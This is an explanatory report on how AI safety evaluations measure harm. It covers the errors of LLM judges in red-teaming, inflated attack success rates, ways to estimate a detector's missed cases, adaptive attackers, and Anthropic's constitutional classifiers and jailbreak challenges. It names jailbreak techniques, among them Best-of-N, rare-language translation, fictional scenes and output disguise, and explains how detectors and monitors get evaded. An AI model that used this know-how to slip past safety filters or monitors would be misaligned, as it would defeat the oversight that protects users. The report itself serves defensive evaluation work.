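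Low recall causes a different problem when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitored transaction agents and caught roughly a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one set of conversations, the judge flagged none of them. With a false positive rate of zero, the formula then divides zero by the recall and returns zero, whether the recall is 20% or 95%. The study concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate.

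### Borrowed error rates

Human labels are expensive, so testers would like to measure R and F once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that this works even when the share of harmful responses changes, as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether a response is truly harmful. That condition fails if the verdict also depends on length, tone or a model's habits of phrasing.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Using the judge's labels, the measured failure rate is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures imply a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. J is 0.6 in both cases, so the tester could not have spotted the problem from overall accuracy or J. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case, in which other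 researchers noticed that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for harmful, a mistake the judges rarely made on other models.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when a judge's error rates on one model's answers are used to correct its scores for another model. Judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions, where the truth is known. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the error rates for one of them produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough gap in J between the two models made the corrected comparison worse than the raw one.

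Checking for such a gap requires labels from each model, so reuse saves much less labelling. Fiedler finds that a different estimator, PPI++, works better when the judge is weak. It starts from the failure rate in a human-labelled sample of the system's own responses and adds λ × (the judge's rate on the test set − the judge's rate on the labelled sample). The weight λ is chosen to reduce the variance. If the judge is useless, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human-labelled sample alone, which is small but not biased by the judge's errors.

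### How far error rates move in red teaming

*A Coin Flip for Safety* measures how much judges' accuracy changes with the attack, the target model and the topic. The researchers, led from the Technical University of Munich, took 100 of HarmBench's 400 test requests and ran five attack methods, one of which was repeating the plain request, on four open-weight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. A first judge, StrongREJECT, screened the responses, and people labelled only those it flagged. They scored each response from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or more as harmful. Of the 6,642 labelled responses, the researchers labelled 2,370 and hired labellers did the other 4,272. The researchers checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

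The researchers then ran four other judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and target. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for the larger Gemma model. Accuracy also differed by topic. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests that judges handled best, average accuracy rose to 70%. The text gives the original average as 57%, but a figure caption gives it as 53%.

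On balanced data, J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 57% gives a J of 0.14. At that J, an error of one point in the reported ASR would shift the corrected rate by about seven points. Changing the cut-off wouldn't help much, because the judges' scores barely separated harmful from harmless responses at any cut-off. A vote among judges wouldn't help much either, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

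The same HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate in Gao's test. Part of the gap is surely real, because Gao used the set that HarmBench's creators had built to validate the classifier. But StrongREJECT's screening also removed nearly all the easy refusals, which any judge gets right, and left the responses that one judge had already flagged as harmful. The labelling rule, which counts partial compliance as harmful even if the content is wrong or useless, may differ as well. "Close to a coin flip" is therefore a fair description of these judges on screened, contested responses, but it understates their accuracy on everything a red-team test produces.

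The 17 March 2026 version of the preprint appears to swap two percentages. It reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The counts are probably right, because the preprint also notes that labels became rarer as the harm score rose. If so, only about one in five responses flagged by StrongREJECT was harmful. The latest version is worth checking before quoting the share.

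Correcting for precision changed which attack looked best. On the smallest target model, the highest uncorrected ASR came from Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered copies of a request and keeps the response that looks most harmful. After the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision for that attack, Best-of-N had the lowest. They give the corrected values only in charts. The labels cover only flagged responses, so the correction can't restore successes that StrongREJECT missed. The reversal still shows the effect of false alarms, which Best-of-N has many chances to produce because it can make up to 10,000 tries per request.

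Gao found that all four judges could be fooled, so a judge's error rate on ordinary responses may understate its error rate on responses an attacker has shaped.

### How false alarms accumulate

Under ASR@N, one false alarm in N attempts is enough to count a goal as reached. For a perfectly safe system, with independent errors, the share of goals that the judge wrongly marks as reached is

1 − (1 − F)ᴺ

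If a judge has a false positive rate of 1%, a system that never produces a harmful response will appear broken on 1% of goals after one attempt at each. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates 39.5% for 50 attempts. After 100 attempts, the figure is 63%. Keeping it below 5% at 100 attempts would require a false positive rate of no more than about one in 2,000. At 10,000 attempts, even a rate of one in 10,000 produces a figure of 63%.

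These figures assume that false alarms are spread evenly across the goals. If the judge often misclassifies refusals on a few topics but is reliable elsewhere, the same average rate affects fewer goals, so 63% is the upper end of the range.

The judge's misses matter less as attempts accumulate. If a system gives ten harmful responses to one goal and the judge has an independent 50% chance of catching each, it misses all ten about once in a thousand times. More attempts don't help if the judge can't detect that kind of response. A judge with tolerable error rates on single responses can still greatly overestimate the success rate on goals, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including how it picks and combines responses.

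*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If one in five flagged responses is harmful and the responses are independent, there is about an 89% chance that ten of them include at least one harmful response. But one in five is an average over many requests. If the system always refuses a particular request, every flag for it is false, and a hundred flags are no better evidence than one. It is safer to have a person read the flagged responses for each goal until one proves harmful or none are left.

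Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. One judge counted any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, and by that rule the attacks succeeded on 100% of the requests. The figure was 80% with a trained classifier and 50% with a Qwen3 model that scored how specific and convincing each response was. Some of the "successes" were incoherent text that contained words from the request. One of the researchers read the responses informally and arrived at about 42%. That reading had no written criteria, so it's a weak reference, but it suggests that much of the 100% was due to the judge's errors.

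### Swapping the judge

Changing only the judge, while keeping the attack and target fixed, shows the judge's influence most directly. In their main test, Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests each, and applied the same three judges. The gap between judges was largest for an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data.

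| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The rare-language attack ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor help.

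No judge was always the strictest. The classifier found no successes for the fictional scenes, where the Qwen3 judge found 56 in 150. The researchers warn that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, since the judges may be using different definitions of success. Nobody had validated the Qwen3 judge in this setting, and the same model helped build some of the attacks. When an attack produced several responses per goal, the judges also differed in how they chose which response to count, so the gaps reflect that choice as well as the verdicts. The target models are small, and two date from 2023, so the only result of current interest is that success rates depend on the judge.

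Commercial testing has the same weakness. Many companies test their systems with scanners, programs that send a catalogue of attacks and report an ASR for each. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, a widely used open-source scanner whose built-in judges mostly match fixed patterns of text. They collected about 23,000 responses from three models across 25 attack categories and compared the verdicts of Garak's judges with those of a language model, Grok-4.1. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of the responses in 22 categories, and on more than half in six of them.

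To decide whether the built-in judges or Grok-4.1 were right, Erez and colleagues used a third judge, GPT-5.2, as the reference. Over the 22 unstable categories, the built-in judges agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 agreed 89% of the time. GPT-5.2 is itself a model, but one of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with it on 93%. The disagreements were ten false alarms and four misses. That makes the reference accurate enough to support the 17-point gap, but not to settle smaller ones, such as the single point between Grok-4.1 and a majority vote of three models.

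The paper's headline figure, that an attack success rate (ASR) can vary by up to ±33 percentage points depending on the judge, is an upper limit on the change between two judges, Grok-4.1 and the reference. The margin for each category is the share of responses on which the two disagree. The ASR would change by that much only if all the disagreements went in the same direction, and in practice some cancel out.

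Replacing the built-in judges in only the few worst categories raised overall accuracy from 72% to 82% for an extra 15 cents per scan. Replacing all of them cost $5.25 and was slightly less accurate than replacing 17, because the simple text patterns worked better in some categories.

### Programs that check what an agent did

For an agent, the judge can be a program that inspects the tool calls, the files or the final state of a database. Such a check gives a definite answer, but it has to be written, increasingly by a model.

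*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write programs that check an agent's work. The tasks are mostly ordinary agent work, such as handling a customer's bank card or fixing a bug, and the program must accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The researchers first had to check the programs that came with the existing benchmarks, which people had been using as ground truth. They confirmed defects affecting 45 of the 267 tasks and removed them. In 35 of those tasks, the software counted skipped tests as passed. In another, the program had to detect whether a malicious script still ran in a browser. If the browser failed to start, no alert appeared, and the program recorded a success. A safety test with the same fault would report a crash as a clean result.

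On the remaining 222 tasks, the programs written by 19 models rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score in the common set-up, with programs that accepted 67% of valid solutions and rejected 95% of invalid ones. Across the models, programs accepted the fewest valid solutions, 28% on average, when they had to judge an interaction or the state it left behind.

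Most of the wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected everything. In one banking task, the program's list of permitted tools left out a harmless look-up that the rules allowed, so it rejected all nine valid solutions because each had used that look-up. The models' own tests often failed to expose such mistakes, either because they covered only solutions the program already allowed or because no valid solution ever passed.

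Yin and colleagues didn't measure ASRs, but a very similar fault can occur in red teaming, where the program has to recognise the attacker's success. A program that recognises only the expected route to a harmful end state will miss an agent that gets there another way, so its recall will be low and the measured ASR too small. A tester can check for this by running the program on several known successes that reached the same harmful state by different routes, along with a run in which the environment crashed. The program should flag every success and report the crash as an error, not as a pass.

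## Estimating recall when the misses are unseen

Reviewers of a live detector usually label only the cases it flagged. Those labels show the detector's precision, which is the share of flags that were correct. Recall also depends on how many harmful cases the detector missed, and reviewers haven't seen those.

Suppose a detector reads 100,000 transcripts and flags 1,000, and reviewers find that 800 of the flagged transcripts are harmful, so precision is 80%. If the other 99,000 transcripts contain no harmful cases, recall is 100%. If they contain 800, recall is 50%, and if they contain 7,200, recall is 10%. The 1,000 labels are consistent with all three possibilities, so labelling the flagged transcripts more carefully wouldn't show which one is true.

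### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem with diagnostic tests and call the resulting error verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, the definitive check, only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold, so they know little about cancers in the other men.

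Cronin and Vickers describe an imaginary screening programme with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of those agree to a biopsy, and 50 have cancer. Doctors also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with a normal scan and find cancer in five. Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But doctors biopsied 75% of the patients with abnormal scans and only 10% of those with normal ones, so most of the missed cancers were never counted.

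Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It scales each group up to its full size:

- Abnormal scans: 50/75 of 100 patients, or about 67 cancers
- Normal scans: 5/40 of 400 patients, or 50 cancers

Corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors picked the 40 patients because they had symptoms, cancer would be more common among them than among the other 360. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, note that the study's own data can't test this assumption, and that precision needs no correction when it holds. It would be the same mistake to treat transcripts that a detector didn't flag but users complained about as a random sample of all unflagged transcripts.

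The corrected figure also changes a lot with each miss found. Recall would be 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100%. The study had found no missed cancers, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%. They suggest planning to verify a random sample of people with negative results that is large enough to contain an adequate number of misses. In medicine this means unnecessary procedures on healthy people, whereas reading an unflagged transcript mainly takes a reviewer's time and intrudes on the user's privacy.

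### Sampling the unflagged cases

For the detector with 1,000 flags, the calculation has four steps:

1. Reviewers label a random sample of 2,000 of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts and find two harmful ones.
2. The estimated harmful share of the unflagged transcripts is 2/2,000, or 0.1%.
3. Applied to all 99,000, that share gives about 99 missed cases.
4. Estimated recall is 800 / (800 + 99), or 89%.

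The Clopper–Pearson interval for two harmful cases in 2,000 is about 0.012% to 0.36%, or 12 to 360 missed cases, so recall could be from about 69% to 98.5%. The uncertainty comes entirely from the unflagged sample, because the reviewers labelled every flag. A sample ten times as large, with 20 harmful cases in 20,000, would narrow the range for recall to about 84% to 93%.

The width of the confidence interval for recall depends mainly on how many harmful cases the reviewers find. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) makes this point about programs that scan agents' transcripts for violations, and notes that random sampling yields few examples when violations are rare.

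A sample with no harmful cases gives an estimated recall of 100%, which is misleading. Even after 2,000 clean transcripts, the harmful share could be as high as 0.15% by the rule of three, which would mean nearly 150 missed cases and a recall of 84%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that people who evaluate their own system by the point estimate alone have an incentive to take a small sample. If 0.1% of the unflagged transcripts are harmful, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. The tester could then report perfect recall, although by the rule of three such a sample is compatible with a recall as low as 35%.

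Reviewers' mistakes also affect the recall estimate. If they wrongly mark one harmless transcript in 1,000 as harmful, a sample of 2,000 will yield about two harmful labels even if the detector missed nothing. An expert can recheck two labels in a few minutes. Harmful transcripts that the reviewers mistook for harmless are much harder to find, since they could be any of the other 1,998.

### What legal document review learned

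Lawyers have worked on this problem for years. A party to a lawsuit may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones, and the other side will want to know how many the search missed. Webber compares methods for estimating the recall of such searches from a sample of the retrieved documents and a sample of the rest.

Small samples tend to make recall look too high. In one of Webber's examples, a search retrieves 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents from a collection of 102,000, so its true recall is 25%. With 100 documents sampled from each group, the estimate averages 31%, because undercounting the missed documents raises the estimate by more than an equal overcount lowers it.

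Textbook intervals also do badly. In a 2009 research exercise on legal search, one team had an estimated recall of 78%, and the textbook interval ran from 49% to 107%. Webber's preferred method gave 45% to 93%. It uses the sample to simulate 40,000 plausible pairs of totals, one for relevant documents retrieved and one for those missed, then calculates recall for each pair and takes the middle 95% of the results. In simulations of legal searches, the method's intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time, compared with 86% for the textbook intervals. For the detector in the running example, Webber's method gives roughly 72% to 97%.

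Webber also examined how to divide the labels between retrieved and unretrieved documents when reviewers can't read everything. Giving 20% to the retrieved documents and 80% to the rest produced close to the narrowest recall interval in most of the cases he tried, but left less evidence about precision.

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) explains that a recall interval is biased if the sample used to calculate it also determined when the review stopped. The same bias arises when a developer lowers a detector's cut-off until a sample shows 90% recall, so the developer needs a fresh sample to measure recall.

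*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors who advertise a "margin of error of ±2%" when they mean only that they took a random sample of 2,400 documents. A sample of that size from the 100,000 transcripts would contain about 22 harmful ones. If the detector had caught 20 of them, the Wilson interval for recall would be 72% to 97%. The two-point margin applies to the share of all transcripts that are harmful and gives almost no information about recall.

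### Looking where misses are likely

Many misses have scores just below the detector's cut-off. Reviewers can find more of them by dividing the unflagged cases into groups by score and sampling the high-scoring group more heavily, a method called stratified sampling.

Suppose 90 of the 99 missed cases are among the 4,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts, and the other nine are spread over the remaining 95,000. If reviewers label 1,000 transcripts from each group, the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 70 to about 33. But they will probably find nothing harmful in the low-scoring sample, and the rule of three then allows up to 285 misses in that group. Adding the 90 from the high-scoring group would put recall at 68%, no better than the lower limit from simple random sampling. The lower limit improves only if reviewers label many more low-scoring transcripts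 or have good evidence that the group contains few misses.

Score-weighted sampling gives each case its own chance of selection, which rises with its score, instead of relying on fixed groups. Each harmful case that reviewers find counts as one divided by that chance. A harmful transcript with a one in two chance of selection stands for two missed cases, and one with a one in 500 chance stands for 500. *TriDrive* (2026), a study of driver monitoring, estimates recall this way, dividing the weighted total of detected events by the weighted total of all events. It notes that weighting can't make up for groups that nobody sampled.

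Pinterest uses score-weighted sampling every day to measure the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method found 6 to 11 times as many violating items as sampling by views alone, for the same sample size. In a simulation, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Making the weights depend much more steeply on the score produced an interval 2.9 times as wide as the moderate weights did. The system measures how common violations are, not a detector's recall, but estimating how many cases a detector missed is the same kind of problem.

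Dobi and colleagues also tested what happens when the scores become less accurate. The estimates stayed essentially unbiased, but the interval widened by up to 63%. This result depends on every item keeping some chance of selection.

A harmful case with a very low score causes the most trouble. In the running example, one harmful transcript with a selection chance of one in 500 would add 500 to the estimated misses and lower recall from 89% to 57%. *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data* (2025), a study of Swedish hate crime reports, describes difficulties with such cases in its simulations. This limitation is serious for AI safety because a detector may confidently score a successful attack as harmless.

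Prediction-powered inference, the family of methods that includes the PPI++ estimator Fiedler tested for judges, can also estimate the number of misses. A second model labels all the unflagged transcripts, and people label a random sample of them. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight on the model's labels, even if the model is biased.

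Suppose the second model flags 150 of the 99,000 transcripts. In the sample of 2,000 that people labelled, it flags the two harmful transcripts and one harmless one, so it overcounts by one in 2,000. With full weight on the model's labels, the corrected estimate is about 100 missed cases, almost the same as before, but its standard error is about a quarter smaller.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that an uninformative model does not reduce the number of human labels needed, so a model that misses the same cases as the detector would contribute little to the recall estimate.

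### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's recall against its false positive rate at every cut-off. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. A tester can compare two detectors fairly by setting each cut-off so that the same share of harmless cases, such as 1%, exceeds it, and then comparing recall.

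When harm is rare, labels on flagged cases are nearly enough to measure the false positive rate. The detector in the running example flagged 200 of roughly 99,000 harmless transcripts, a rate of 0.2%, and a few hundred more or fewer missed cases would hardly change it. Measuring recall still requires labels on unflagged cases. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had a definitive check, mostly those with high test results. The true area under the ROC curve was 0.75, but 95% of the estimates corrected for this selective checking fell between 0.58 and 0.86.

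Lowering the cut-off can add many false alarms. Suppose a lower cut-off catches 50 of the 99 missed transcripts but raises the false positive rate from 0.2% to 2%. Recall rises from 89% to about 95%, but the number of harmless transcripts flagged grows from 200 to about 1,980. That is about 36 more false alarms for each additional harmful transcript caught, and precision falls from 80% to 30%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether a false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time or blocks a response to a legitimate user.

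Detectors' default cut-offs can produce very different false positive rates. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (ICML 2026), Punjabi tested five widely used detectors from five vendors on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts. At default settings, their false positive rates ranged from 5% to 92%. The prompts came from two collections of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the rates on ordinary traffic are probably lower. But the spread is wide enough to make any comparison of recall at default settings unreliable.

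Punjabi then calibrated each detector by setting a separate threshold for each prompt, based on the scores of that prompt's paraphrases. If a harmless prompt and its paraphrases are interchangeable, the original is no more likely than any paraphrase to have the highest score, so the false alarm rate has a known limit. After calibration, the detectors flagged 11% to 23% of harmless content. Before calibration, the five detectors had caught between 36% and 100% of the harmful prompts on JailbreakBench, a public test set. Afterwards, Llama Guard 4 caught 42% and the other four caught 10% to 14%.

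Those four detectors flagged harmful prompts about as rarely as harmless ones, so much of their earlier recall may have come from flagging almost anything that looked suspicious. The calibration method may also explain part of the fall in recall. If a harmful prompt's paraphrases score as high as the prompt itself, a detector whose threshold is based on those paraphrases will often miss the prompt, however good the detector is. The result is therefore strong evidence against trusting default thresholds, but weaker evidence that these detectors would do so badly with a single threshold for all prompts.

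### Recall on a fixed test set

A developer can see which cases a detector misses by testing it on cases already known to be harmful. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, assembled 417 harmful prompts from public test sets and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. They applied ten attack methods and recorded how often several filters flagged the resulting prompts and the models' responses.

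For prompts, the detection rate measures recall, because every prompt has a harmful goal. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, OpenAI's moderation service caught between 5% and 86% of prompts, depending on the attack, so a single recall figure is of little use without the name of the attack.

For responses, Xin and colleagues calculate the detection rate by dividing the number of flagged responses by the number of harmful goals. This differs from recall because the model refused many of the requests, and a good filter should let a refusal through. Under one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, their judge classified 31% of responses as harmful and OpenAI's service flagged 11%. If both figures cover the same responses, recall was at most 11/31, or 35%. Under another attack, the judge classified 38% as harmful and Llama Guard flagged 88%. On the same assumption, Llama Guard's recall was at least 68%, but its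 precision was at most 43%. The detection rate for responses can therefore be high because of false alarms or low because the model refused many requests.

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack they tried can be detected by at least one filter. To get that coverage, a developer would have to run all the filters together, and their false alarms would add up too.

A fixed test set also doesn't reproduce the mix of harm in real traffic. If a detector catches 95% of requests about weapons and 50% of requests about fraud, its recall is 73% on a set with equal numbers of each. Its recall is 55% in traffic where nine in ten harmful requests concern fraud and the rest concern weapons. Developers have good reason to report results from both a fixed set and a sample of unflagged traffic, because the sample measures recall on the actual mix and the fixed set provides enough examples of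 harms too rare to appear in the sample.

### When judge and detector miss the same cases

Paying people to read large samples of unflagged cases is expensive, so testers often have an automated judge label them. This works poorly if the judge tends to miss the same things as the detector. Suppose a system produces 1,000 harmful responses and the detector blocks 900, so its true miss rate is 10%. If the judge recognises only ten of the 100 that got through, the measured miss rate is about 1%.

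Correcting the measured miss rate requires the judge's recall on the responses that the detector missed, which is only 10%. If the judge recognises all 900 of the blocked responses, its recall on the whole set is 910 out of 1,000, or 91%. Dividing the measured 1% by 91% gives a corrected miss rate of 1.1%, far below the actual 10%. If the judge's errors were independent of the detector's, the judge would have recognised about 91 of the 100 missed responses, and dividing by its overall recall would have worked.

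A shared blind spot can also affect the choice of test cases. In *Defense-as-Skill*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a guard that checks the actions of AI agents. An attacker program repeatedly revised its attack until a judge confirmed that the agent had done something harmful, and only confirmed attacks entered the test set of 206. For one agent model, the guard lowered the success rate from 48% to 10% on the kinds of attack used to develop it. The set left out any harm that the judge couldn't recognise, so the 10% doesn't cover such harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has a similar gap, because people labelled only the responses that a first judge had flagged.

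The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the cases that both the detector and the judge passed as harmless. In a similar check at Pinterest, a language model labels the daily sample, and people review a random part of it, whatever the model's verdict. Dobi and colleagues draw this part by the same weighted procedure as the main sample, because conveniently available examples can give the wrong error rates. For agents, a tester can also use a judge that relies on different evidence from the detector. If the detector reads only the conversation, for example, the judge can check the final state of the files.

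## Recall against an attacker who adapts

Fixed test sets and samples of live traffic both measure recall on existing attacks. An attacker who has seen how the detector behaves can choose different ones, and Xin and colleagues found that detection rates varied widely with the choice of attack. Recall therefore depends on both the detector and the distribution of attacks.

### Average, attacker-specific and worst-case recall

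Let A be any source of harmful cases, such as a test set, a month of traffic or one attacker. The recall of a detector d on that source is

recall(d, A) = Pr[d flags x], for a harmful case x drawn from A

Average recall is the recall on a fixed set that mixes many attacks. Attacker-specific recall is the recall on the cases that one named attacker or attack method produces. Worst-case recall is the lowest recall that any attacker can bring about with a given budget and level of access:

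worst-case recall(d) = the minimum of recall(d, A) over all attackers A within those limits

The attacker's budget covers time, money, skill and number of queries. Access covers what the attacker knows about the detector and what the attacker sees after each query, which could be the detector's score or only a refusal. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing machine-learning defences, recommends stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in advance, and assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works.

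A detector's average recall can be far higher than its recall against the attack it catches least often. In Xin and colleagues' test, OpenAI's service caught an equally weighted average of 57% of the prompts across nine attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. An attacker who can use any of the nine will pick the one that the service catches 5% of the time. If the testers had left that attack out, the average would have been 64%, with no change in the detector.

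Testing can only put an upper bound on worst-case recall. If one attacker gets recall down to 40%, the worst case is 40% or lower, apart from sampling error. If the lowest recall ten attackers reach is 95%, an eleventh might still get it down to 10%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypassed 12 recently published defences, with success rates above 90% for most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

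A tester can tighten the bound by pooling attacks and counting a goal as a miss if any attack gets past the detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends taking the best attack for each case before averaging, as this does.

High recall may also mean that the attack was weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing for this by running the same attack on a version of the defence with a known weakness. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the real defence is poor evidence that the defence is robust. A red team could do the same with a detector that the developer has deliberately made to miss one kind of case. An attack that passes this check may still miss weaknesses that are harder to find.

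### How adaptation moves the cases

Suppose a detector catches 99% of direct harmful requests and 20% of disguised ones. At launch, 98% of harmful requests are direct, so recall is 97.4%. Recall falls to 59.5% when half are disguised and to 20% when all are. The detector still catches the same share of each kind, but recall falls because attackers have switched to disguised requests.

This shift doesn't require much skill. People whose requests fail try something else, and the methods that succeed stay in use and spread. A random sample of unflagged traffic will eventually pick up the change, but each sample measures recall only against the attacks in use when reviewers drew it, so the earlier estimate, though correct for its month, no longer applies.

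Attacks that evade a detector can also make the model's answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly in normal use, 49% under one attack that disguised its output and 32.3% under another. Recall counts each miss as a full failure, so it can overstate the harm from attacks like these. Cunningham and colleagues find the drop in accuracy only slightly reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that others could preserve more of the model's ability.

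### Keeping tuning attacks out of the test

Developers use known attacks to train a detector, set its cut-off and choose between versions. Each step fits the detector to those attacks, so developers can't also use them to measure its recall on new ones. Even choosing between versions can inflate the measured recall. If a developer compares 20 detectors on 100 attacks, and each has a true recall of 90% with independent errors, the best will score about 95% by luck.

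Holding out whole attackers or whole techniques is better than splitting the prompts at random, because one person's prompts tend to resemble each other and a random split puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. For one comparison of detectors, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. They also used this test set to choose the weights for combining pairs of detectors. The resulting bias is probably small, because each pair has only one weight and equal weighting was close to the best for the best-performing pair.

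Even held-out attackers wrote their prompts against an earlier system, so those prompts only show how the new detector handles old attacks. To measure recall against adaptation, the developer has to freeze the new detector and let people attack it. *Obfuscated Gradients* compares a final adaptive attack of this kind to the use of test data in machine learning. If the developer then changes the detector, those attacks become tuning data, and the changed detector needs a new round of attacks. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn from experience that relying on synthetic tests alone can lead to overfitting.

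### Constitutional classifiers on a prepared test set

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented case of one defence going through all these kinds of test. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation. A "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language, and a language model uses it to write large numbers of harmless and harmful examples. The developers vary these examples by translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak styles, then train two detectors on them. One detector reads the user's input, and the other reads the protected model's output as it appears and can stop it partway through.

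To test a version of the classifiers aimed at chemical weapons, the team built a set of 5,681 attempts to jailbreak the model into answering the same ten questions, using techniques and text transformations that were absent from the training pipeline. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% of attempts succeeded without the classifiers and fewer than 5% succeeded with them. Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the second figure as 4.4% and describes the test as 10,000 synthetic prompts, so the two accounts may not refer to exactly the same set.

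The fall from 86% to 4.4% implies that the classifiers had an average recall of about 95% on attempts that would have got past the model's own training. The held-out set was well separated from tuning, but perhaps not completely, because the team chose the cut-offs to maximise recall on its jailbreak dataset and describes the held-out set as a subset of that dataset.

The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. No single transformation in the test set got answers to all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the classifiers also protect against universal jailbreaks.

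### The same approach against people

Anthropic had already tested an earlier prototype against human attackers. It invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find, and about 183 actively took part. They knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the effort, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that elicited answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

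However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it couldn't have been deployed. The bounty shows what a very strict detector can withstand, but it doesn't measure the recall of the later version, which has a much lower refusal rate.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent roughly 3,700 hours. For five days nobody got through all eight questions. On the last two days four participants did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. (The company's later summary, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, attributes the universal jailbreak to a bug bounty, but the 2025 account places it in this public challenge.)

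Nearly everyone failed, so an average over all those chats would probably have made the detector look excellent. The one universal jailbreak isn't enough to calculate recall precisely either, because the participant may have needed several tries at each question. But it shows that one strategy could get detailed answers across the whole set of questions, which the prepared test had given no reason to expect.

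The challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, which was the right choice for a measurement because the result then applies to a single detector.

### The second generation

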